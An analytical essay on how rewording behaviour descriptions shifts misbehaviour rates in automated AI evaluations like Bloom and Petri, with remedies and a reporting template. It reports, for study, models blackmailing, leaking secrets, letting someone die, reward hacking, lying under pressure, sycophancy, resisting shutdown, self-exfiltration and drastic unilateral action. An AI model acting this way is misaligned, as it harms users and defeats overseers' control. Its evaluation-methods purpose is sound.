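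The definition stayed the same throughout. If one definition leaves room for such different questions, small changes in its wording could affect which of them the generator writes. The re-analysis can't show how large that effect would be. The original generator was Claude-0.5, an internal Anthropic model from 2022, and the team suggests that its age could explain the original gaps. The fall to 2–3 points reflects the new generator, the new format and the topic prompts together, and none of it is an effect of wording alone.

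In the same experiment, the separability of human-written and model-written questions fell from 99% to 70% with the topic prompts. If the 70% figure held for new questions and the two sets were equally large, their total variation distance would still be at least 0.4. Reassuringly, the two sets gave nearly the same rates even though their texts remained quite different. So when two wordings produce visibly different cases, the rates may still be similar.

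The team left the topic prompts out of the final released data sets. They had no reason to treat the human-written questions as the standard, and wanted more variety than those questions offered.

### New scenarios from the same descriptions

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) examined whether language models can predict their own behaviour, and compared their predictions with several other methods. One method tested each model on new scenarios written from a description of the original test. The results show how much of a benchmark's pattern a description can reproduce.

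The study covered nine evaluations and nine models from six labs, and tested three of the models both with and without reasoning. Each evaluation measures a behaviour under different conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and its rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. For each condition, GPT-5.5 wrote 25 scripts from an abstract description, each with up to five user messages. The study ran every script twice on each model, and a separate grader judged whether the behaviour appeared. The demographic bias test used a paired version of this procedure, in which only the person's demographic details changed.

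For each model and evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar correlated the rates on the new scenarios with the benchmark rates across conditions. A high correlation means that the conditions that produced the behaviour most often in the benchmark also did so in the new scenarios. The average correlation was only 0.14. In a second version, GPT-5.5 also read a description of how the benchmark worked and ten of its test cases, which it could reuse or adapt, and the average was 0.11.

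| Evaluation | Conditions | Description only | With ten real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias | 33 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Misuse of tools under pressure | 10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 23 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Sycophancy | 23 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Reward hacking | 23 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| Breaking an airline's policy | 7 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| Handing a customer to a human | 7 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
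| Lying under pressure | 9 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Agentic misalignment | 24 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

Some of these rows rest on very few conditions, so a difference between 0.11 and 0.26 means little. Random error in the rates also pulls correlations towards zero. Suppose that a model's true rates average 30% and have a standard deviation of 10 points across conditions (invented figures). With 50 independent runs per condition on the new scenarios, a perfect correlation would appear as 0.84. If the two runs of each script always gave the same result, it would appear as 0.74. The benchmark rates also contain errors, but Blandfort and Pawar excluded the noisiest rates, and even the worst they kept would lower the correlation only to about 0.5. On these assumptions, noise cannot explain an average of 0.14.

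Rates on the new scenarios were also 11 points lower than the benchmark rates on average, and the typical error for a single condition was 20 points in either direction. These are the closest figures to an estimate of how far a rate can move when someone writes new cases from a description, but they include random error, and the average covers accuracy and demographic bias as well as harmful behaviour.

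These correlations don't measure the effect of wording, because no description changed and the benchmark cases had not been generated from these descriptions. A short scripted conversation also replaced much more elaborate tests. The original airline evaluation, for instance, gives the model working tools, a reservation database and a policy of about 1,300 words. Two suites that Bloom generated from two wordings would have far more in common than the scripted conversations and the original tests do. The correlations also compare conditions within one model, so they don't show whether the models would keep their ranking.

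Blandfort and Pawar also predicted a model's benchmark rates from the average rates of the other models on the original cases, with an average correlation of 0.53. This was usually more informative than the model's own behaviour in new scenarios, which suggests that the rates depend heavily on the particular cases.

Agentic misalignment, which covers blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die, was the clearest exception. The new scenarios did better here than the average of the other models, at 0.56 against 0.30. Blandfort and Pawar think the generator, which had only the description, reduced each scenario to the decision that mattered. When it also had the original prompts, it copied their email-inbox format but rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave. In the lethal scenario, models that had chosen the harmful action in up to 85% of the original runs behaved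 well in nearly all the copies.

In Bloom's self-preference study, by contrast, copying the format of an example raised the rates. The two results are compatible. The format in Bloom's examples included the label on the model's own work, which made self-preference easy to show, whereas an inbox is part of the setting for blackmail and doesn't prompt it. A phrase in a behaviour description could therefore raise the rates if it names what brings the behaviour about, but might not if it names only the surroundings.

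The effect of the ten real cases also shows how easily a small study can mislead. Blandfort and Pawar found that the cases improved the correlation by 0.22 in the data they used to tune their methods. They recorded in advance that they expected this gain to reappear in the final test, but the change there was −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.09.

### Patterns that survived new cases

Other studies found results that held up when a different model wrote part of the test. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored 49 models on emotional support, using 30 scenarios in each of seven areas, such as grief and loneliness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios for four areas and GPT-5.4 wrote the rest. Each family of models had its own pattern of change from one release to the next. The Claude 4.5 releases,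 for example, changed mainly on cognitive qualities, while Gemini's changed mainly on emotional ones. These patterns appeared in all seven areas, and therefore with both models' scenarios.

A pattern that holds when both the topic and the generator change is fairly robust. However, no area had scenarios from both generators, so the study can't show how much the choice of generator moved the scores. For example, if one generator lowered every model's score by a full point, the family patterns would stay the same. The study also used the same definitions of the qualities for every scenario, so it didn't test the effect of rewording them.

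Huang and colleagues also swapped the model that played the user. Their main finding was that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back advice when someone only wants to be heard, by 2.44 points on a 10-point scale. With simulated users from three model families, the drop ranged from 1.38 to 2.22 points. GPT-5 did worse each time, but the largest drop was 1.6 times the smallest. Researchers could rely on any of these tests to tell which of two models behaves better, but not to measure the size of the difference.

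A single instruction to the target model had a bigger effect. On the same 30 scenarios, Huang and colleagues told the models to reflect and validate, and not to advise unless asked. GPT-5's score rose by 3.46 points, which put it above GPT-4.1's score without the instruction. GPT-4.1's score rose by only 0.75, with an interval that included zero. Other judges also scored GPT-5 higher with the instruction, but by only 1.5 to 1.7 points.

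In Bloom, one wording might lead the generator to put an instruction like this in the target model's system prompt, and another might not. The rates could then differ a lot between the two wordings for one target model and hardly at all for another. The case mix might look normal, because the scenarios could cover the same topics.

Tests of ability also provide some evidence, although they don't measure propensities. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools and images, GPT-5.4 rewrote scenarios originally generated by Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from the same outlines. Agents ranked similarly on 100 scenarios from each model, with a rank correlation of 0.80. GPT-5.4 did worse on its own scenarios than on Gemini's, but the success rates aren't comparable because only the original scenarios had been verified by humans and checked to make sure they could be solved.

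The identical outlines probably explain much of this agreement. An outline settles what happens in a scenario, whereas a reworded behaviour description leaves that to the generator. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested an even narrower change, keeping all 403 scenarios and their dialogues and having another model rewrite only the right and wrong responses that evaluators had to tell apart. Accuracy changed by an average of 0.5 points. This suggests that the style of the responses mattered little, but the original model had still planned every scenario.

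### Rewording a prompt for the target model

Among the studies that reword what the target model reads, *Propensity Inference* (2026) comes closest to the subject because it measures unwanted behaviour. It placed models in fixed environments and varied features of each one. Rephrasing the user's instructions had almost no effect on how often the models did something unsanctioned. Changes relevant to the task, such as different instructions about when to escalate a problem or an alert that looked theatrical, had large effects.

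There is some reason to expect only a small shift when a synonym reaches the target model unchanged. But when the synonym is in a behaviour description, the generator may write a different situation because of it, which could cause a larger shift.

Paraphrases can also have moderate effects on tasks unrelated to safety. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) examined models that stand in for human participants in psychological experiments. The researchers wrote three equivalent versions of the instructions, which differed in how they framed the role, laid out the participant's details and stated the task. Across four combinations of model and experiment, the best and worst versions differed by at most 13.3 points. In each combination, this gap was smaller than the gap between four designs for the simulated participant, which changed the specifications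 given to the model and not just the phrasing.

*AlienBench* (2026), which tests how novel a model's inventions are, compared its standard prompt with five alternatives written by hand. The most sensitive model, Mistral Large 4, had an average score of 5.16 with the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the alternatives. Some of this variation is chance, because there were only ten responses to each new prompt. But someone who had used only the standard prompt couldn't have known that it gave the lowest score of the six.

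## Reducing the dependence and reporting what remains

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much an ordinary rewording changes a rate, so researchers can't subtract the effect. But they can limit what a rewording affects, or test several wordings and report how much the results differ. Every remedy leaves some of the dependence in place, and a few mainly hide it.

### Freezing the cases

The simplest remedy is to generate one suite of cases and reuse it for every target model. Later rewordings then can't affect the cases, and rates measured months apart are comparable. The judge's description has to stay the same too, or rewording it can still change the scores.

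However, a frozen suite keeps the emphasis of the wording that produced it. In the invented self-preservation example, a researcher who froze a suite generated from the full definition would keep reporting 38%, while one who used the version without the shutdown clause would keep reporting 23%. Neither would notice a problem, because each suite would produce much the same result every time. Comparisons between models are fair in that every model faces the same cases, but they hold only for that mix of cases.

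Freezing a suite also brings back a problem that automatic generation was meant to solve. Gupta and colleagues point out that hand-built tests can lose their validity when they leak into training data or models' abilities change quickly. A researcher could guard against this by generating a fresh suite from the same seed configuration every few months. If a new model did much better on the old suite than on the fresh one, and older models did not, leakage would be a likely reason.

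Long conversations are harder to freeze because the simulated user has to respond to the target model. The conversations will differ even if the scenarios stay fixed.

### Freezing a definition with exclusions

A researcher who needs new cases can freeze the definition instead and state what doesn't count. Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, did this for six behaviours, including cooperation, betrayal and sabotage. Their system turns a behaviour description into multiplayer text games in which a model can show the behaviour. They used the same definition of each behaviour for all their results, and their system wrote one scoring rubric per behaviour before it selected any games.

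Keeping the rubric fixed doesn't seem to have made the scoring less accurate. On 57 cases from existing games, verdicts based on the general rubric agreed with a human reviewer 86% of the time, against 77% for rubrics written specially for each game. On 54 cases from newly generated games, the figures were 89% and 83%. The samples are too small to show that the general rubric is better, but they give no reason to write a new one for every game. Petri Bloom writes a new rubric with each suite, so reusing one may be worth trying there.

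The exclusions are less convincing. Three of the six definitions end with the sentence "Ordinary competent play that does not meet this definition is excluded." This adds nothing logically, because play that doesn't meet a definition is already outside it, though it might make a judge more cautious about calling hard bargaining betrayal. A more useful exclusion names a borderline case and settles it. For example, the self-preservation definition could say that a system that argues against its shutdown but then complies does not count.

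A frozen definition can also contain a phrase that the judge misreads. The definition of cooperation in *Fig* requires a "mutually beneficial outcome", and the judge sometimes took "beneficial" to mean winning the game. In Avalon, a game of hidden roles, players cooperated in 15 runs, but the judge counted only two as successful, mostly because the player who had cooperated was later assassinated. Correcting the phrase would require releasing a new version of the definition, and new results could not be compared with the old ones, at least until someone rescored the old transcripts.

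Readers also need to know which text the researchers froze. The paper's main text describes cooperation as "working with another agent", while the frozen definition in the appendix says "coordinating actions with another agent". Two players who help each other without any agreement might count as cooperating under the main text's description but not under the frozen definition. Anyone who copied the definition from the main text would unknowingly use a different wording.

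Even the right description, copied exactly, doesn't fully determine what the cases will be like. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* provides good evidence of this from Petri, where the seed instruction serves as the description. The researchers kept 149 seed instructions fixed but had the auditor revise each of its actions to look more like real use. The audits became longer, more gradual and less blunt for every target model examined.

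The target models' results moved in opposite directions. The number of transcripts in which Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with a harmful request made to look legitimate, or behaved similarly, rose from 4 to 19. GPT-5.5's overall score for concerning behaviour fell, largely because the new audits rarely created the emergencies in which it had taken drastic action on its own. Some audits had strayed from their instructions, but GPT-5.5's score fell just as much on those that had followed them closely, so the instructions evidently allowed quite different tests.

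### Examples, framings and quotas

Example transcripts can keep the format of a suite consistent while the description changes. However, someone has to find or write the transcripts, and the rate then depends on them, as it did when Gupta and colleagues added one to their self-preference tests. Two laboratories using the same description with different transcripts could disagree as much as two using different descriptions. It is safer to include one transcript for each type of case than four of the same type, and to publish them all.

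Prompting for varied framings takes less work. The multiple-choice pipeline described at the start adds a random framing instruction to each batch of 40 questions, which could stop a single word in the definition from setting the tone of the whole test. But 200 questions need only five batches, so they use at most five of the fifteen framings. One wording might get the historical setting and the moral dilemma, and another the yes-or-no question and the scientific experiment. A researcher comparing wordings should therefore give each the same framings in the same order.

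Framings also often vary a question's setting, such as a hospital, a law firm or ancient Rome, when the target model's behaviour may depend more on whether anyone threatens to shut the model down.

A researcher can control the case mix directly with a quota, requesting a fixed number of each type of case, such as 40 about shutdown, 30 about goals and 30 about resources. If the generator meets the quota, the mix is the same for every wording.

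The quota has to apply to the finished suite. Gu and colleagues generated ten candidate games for each behaviour, but after their checks the number of usable scenarios from these games ranged from three for sabotage to six for cooperation. A pipeline that discards weak questions could leave some types short of their quota in the same way if its filter removes more questions of those types. The researcher then has to keep generating questions until every type meets its quota, which can take many attempts for a type that the description barely suggests.

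Quotas can't control differences within a type, such as whether a shutdown is permanent. The researcher also has to choose the proportions, and there is rarely an obviously correct choice. Still, stated proportions are easier to criticise than unstated ones that result from the generator's defaults.

### Reweighting to a declared mix

Once a suite exists, a researcher can get much of the benefit of a quota by reweighting the results. Survey researchers do the same when their sample contains too many older people. The researcher declares a share $w_k^*$ for each type of case, preferably before seeing any rates, and calculates

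$$R^*=\sum_k w_k^*\,\hat r_k,$$

where $\hat r_k$ is the measured rate on cases of type *k*.

Here is an invented example with 100 cases from each of two wordings:

| Type of case | Declared share | Cases from A | Rate on A's cases | Cases from B | Rate on B's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 40% | 50 | 60% | 20 | 55% |
| Goals | 30% | 30 | 20% | 30 | 23% |
| Resources | 30% | 20 | 10% | 50 | 12% |
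| **Unweighted rate** | | | **38%** | | **24%** |
| **Reweighted rate** | | | **33%** | | **33%** |

For wording A, the calculation is 0.4 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 33%. The 14-point gap disappears because nearly all of it came from the mix.

Reweighting needs no new runs, but it makes some results less precise. Wording B produced only 20 shutdown cases, and these now carry 40% of the weight in its rate. The 95% margin of error on that rate grows from about 8 points to about 10, assuming independent runs. Reweighting also doesn't remove differences within a type or the scoring effect.

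The method fails altogether when a wording produces no cases of some type. Suppose that wording C yields 80 shutdown cases with a rate of 62.5%, 20 goal cases with a rate of 20%, and nothing about resources. Then

$$R^*_C=0.4(0.625)+0.3(0.2)+0.3\,r=0.31+0.3\,r,$$

where *r* is the target model's unknown rate on resource cases. All that follows from the data is that the reweighted rate lies between 31% and 61%.

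The gap is best handled by reporting the range or generating the missing cases, because the two ways of filling it from existing data can mislead. Dropping the missing type and rescaling the other shares gives 44%, but this is the rate for a different mix. Using the 10% from wording A's resource cases gives 34%, which is close to the other rates, but it assumes that resource cases written from C would have produced the same rate as those written from A, which is part of what the comparison was supposed to test. A type with only two cases is nearly as bad as a missing one, since a change of result in one of them would move the reweighted rate by 15 points.

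### Pooling several rewordings

Pooling averages results across wordings without trying to remove the differences between them. As the invented table of six wordings showed, spreading a fixed number of runs over more wordings gives a more precise average, so the researcher doesn't need more runs in total.

Each wording needs its own pass through the generator, which is cheap for multiple-choice questions but less so for elaborate tests. Gu and colleagues put the cost of building the tests for one behaviour at about $210, before running any of them, so six wordings would cost about $1,260.

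The 12 rephrased seed instructions in *Improving Evaluation Realism* are a small version of this remedy. The paper reports its coding results for the originals and the rephrasings together, so a reader can't tell from those results whether the two sets performed similarly. In one pooled result, placing Sonnet 4.6 inside Claude Code, the software in which people normally use it for programming, raised the audits' realism win rate from 9% to 21%. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the target model ranked the audit as more realistic than a real transcript.

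An appendix reports the original and rephrased versions separately for another set of seeds, which recreated 50 ordinary programming tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target. Rephrasing the seeds barely changed the win rate, which went from 15% to 16% in standard Petri audits and from 10% to 11% in audits inside Claude Code.

When the researchers compared the two kinds of audit directly, however, the Claude Code version won 45% of the time with the original seeds and 58% with the rephrased ones. The kind of audit that looked more realistic changed with the wording, but with only 100 judgments behind each figure, the 13-point difference could be chance. The comparison measured how realistic the audits looked, so it doesn't show how rewording affects the rate of misbehaviour, but it is still a reason to report each version separately.

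Pooling also assumes that the rewordings describe the same behaviour, but some of the rephrased coding seeds may change it. One original has the auditor monitor whether the target model attempts self-exfiltration (copying itself to an outside server). Its rephrasing adds "or otherwise acts on that information", which could include a model that merely reports the security hole. Another original specifies "some debugging task", while its rephrasing specifies one in which shortcuts or gaming a benchmark might be tempting, which could well produce more reward hacking. The equivalence check with raters would help catch the first kind of change, and comparing the cases would help catch the second.

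A pooled average can't correct an error that all the wordings share. If six descriptions of self-preservation all mention shutdown first, the suites they produce may all have too few cases about goals.

### Why a repeatable result may still be wrong

A measurement is *repeatable* if it gives similar results when repeated in the same way, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Most of Bloom's elicitation rates were repeatable, but every repeat used the same description. If that description leads the generator to neglect half of the behaviour, the generator may neglect it in every repeat.

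Claude 3 Haiku's rates on the two sets of power-seeking questions differ so much that the sets give nearly opposite impressions of the model. A researcher who had only one set could not discover this by repeating it, even a hundred times.

Agreement with people is better evidence of validity. Opus 4.1's scores on 40 Bloom transcripts had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human labels, the highest of the 11 judges Gupta and colleagues tried. But this checks only the scoring, because labels on finished transcripts don't show which situations the generator never wrote.

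The most direct test of Bloom as a whole was the comparison described earlier, in which it distinguished quirky models from ordinary ones for nine of ten quirks. The models that simulated the user and judged the conversation had no access to the quirky model's instructions, so they couldn't copy the answer from them.

After reading the transcripts, Gupta and colleagues attributed the one exception, self-promotion, to the ordinary model's own behaviour. They may be right, but a description of self-promotion broad enough to include normal helpfulness would produce the same result. Reading the transcripts with that description in mind wouldn't reveal that it was too broad.

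The test still can't show that another wording would have worked as well, because each quirky model and the generator worked from the same description. Suppose the description says that the model becomes more enthusiastic with every reply. The quirky model follows that sentence, and the generator writes conversations long enough to reveal the change. A generator given only the phrase "excessive enthusiasm" might write single questions and miss the quirk.

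A better version would use different wordings for the two roles. The researcher writes descriptions A and B of one quirk, checks that they are equivalent, and uses each to instruct a quirky model. The generator then writes suites from each description, and all three models, including the ordinary one, take every suite. A third wording goes to the judge throughout, so that neither A nor B has an advantage in the scoring. These elicitation rates are invented:

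| | Cases written from A | Cases written from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Model instructed with A** | 84% | 70% |
| **Model instructed with B** | 66% | 80% |
| **Ordinary model** | 10% | 14% |

The quirky model's rate is on average 70 points above the ordinary model's when the model and the cases share a wording, and 56 points above when their wordings differ. The evaluation still detects the quirk easily with different wordings, but 14 points of the original difference came from the match. If the difference had fallen close to zero, the evaluation would have been detecting little more than the shared wording.

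With three suites of 50 runs per cell, this design takes 900 runs for each quirk, three times as many as the original test. Adding a suite written for an unrelated quirk would also be sensible. A clear separation on that suite would suggest that the quirky prompt makes the model behave oddly in general.

Even this version would be an easy test, because a model told to show a quirk usually shows it strongly. The models researchers want to compare may differ by only a few points, and a wording that detects strong enthusiasm could still rank two mildly enthusiastic models poorly.

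### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge how much a rate depends on its wording:

- The exact description that the generator and the judge received, including any exclusions. A summary written for readers is itself a rewording. If the researcher tried other drafts and rejected them after looking at sample cases, the report should say how many, since Gupta and colleagues describe such adjustment as a normal part of using Bloom.
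- The seed configuration, with the example transcripts, the models in each role and the judge's marking scheme.
- The number of rewordings, the number of suites from each, and how the researcher checked that the rewordings were equivalent.
- The case mix for each wording, with the target model's rate on each type of case. Readers can then reweight the results to a mix they care about.
- The rate for each wording and not only the average. The highest and lowest are a minimum, and with several suites per wording the researcher can also estimate how much of the spread is chance.
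- Whether the ranking of the models held under every wording, and which wordings changed it.

A short report could look like this. All the figures are invented, and those for model X come from the earlier table of six wordings.

> Self-preservation here means acting to keep oneself running, or to protect one's goals, at the user's expense. Arguing against a shutdown and then complying does not count. Model X scored 7 or more in 20% of 1,800 runs (95% interval 14% to 26%). The runs came from six wordings of this description, with three suites of 100 cases for each wording. Raters who used different wordings agreed at most 2 points less often than raters who shared one. The judge used the wording above for every suite. Model X's rate ranged from 12% to 28% across wordings, and the share of shutdown cases ranged from 28% to 52%. After reweighting the cases to 40% shutdown, 30% goals and 30%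 resources, model X's rate ranged from 15% to 24%. Model Y averaged 26% on the same cases, 6 points more than model X (95% interval 2 to 10). Its rate was higher than model X's with five of the six wordings and one point lower with wording 5 (24% against 25%). The appendix contains all six wordings, the seed configurations and the rates for each type of case.

Both intervals treat the six wordings as the data points. An interval that treated the 1,800 runs as independent would put model X between 18% and 22%, which is much too narrow for a claim about self-preservation under any reasonable wording.
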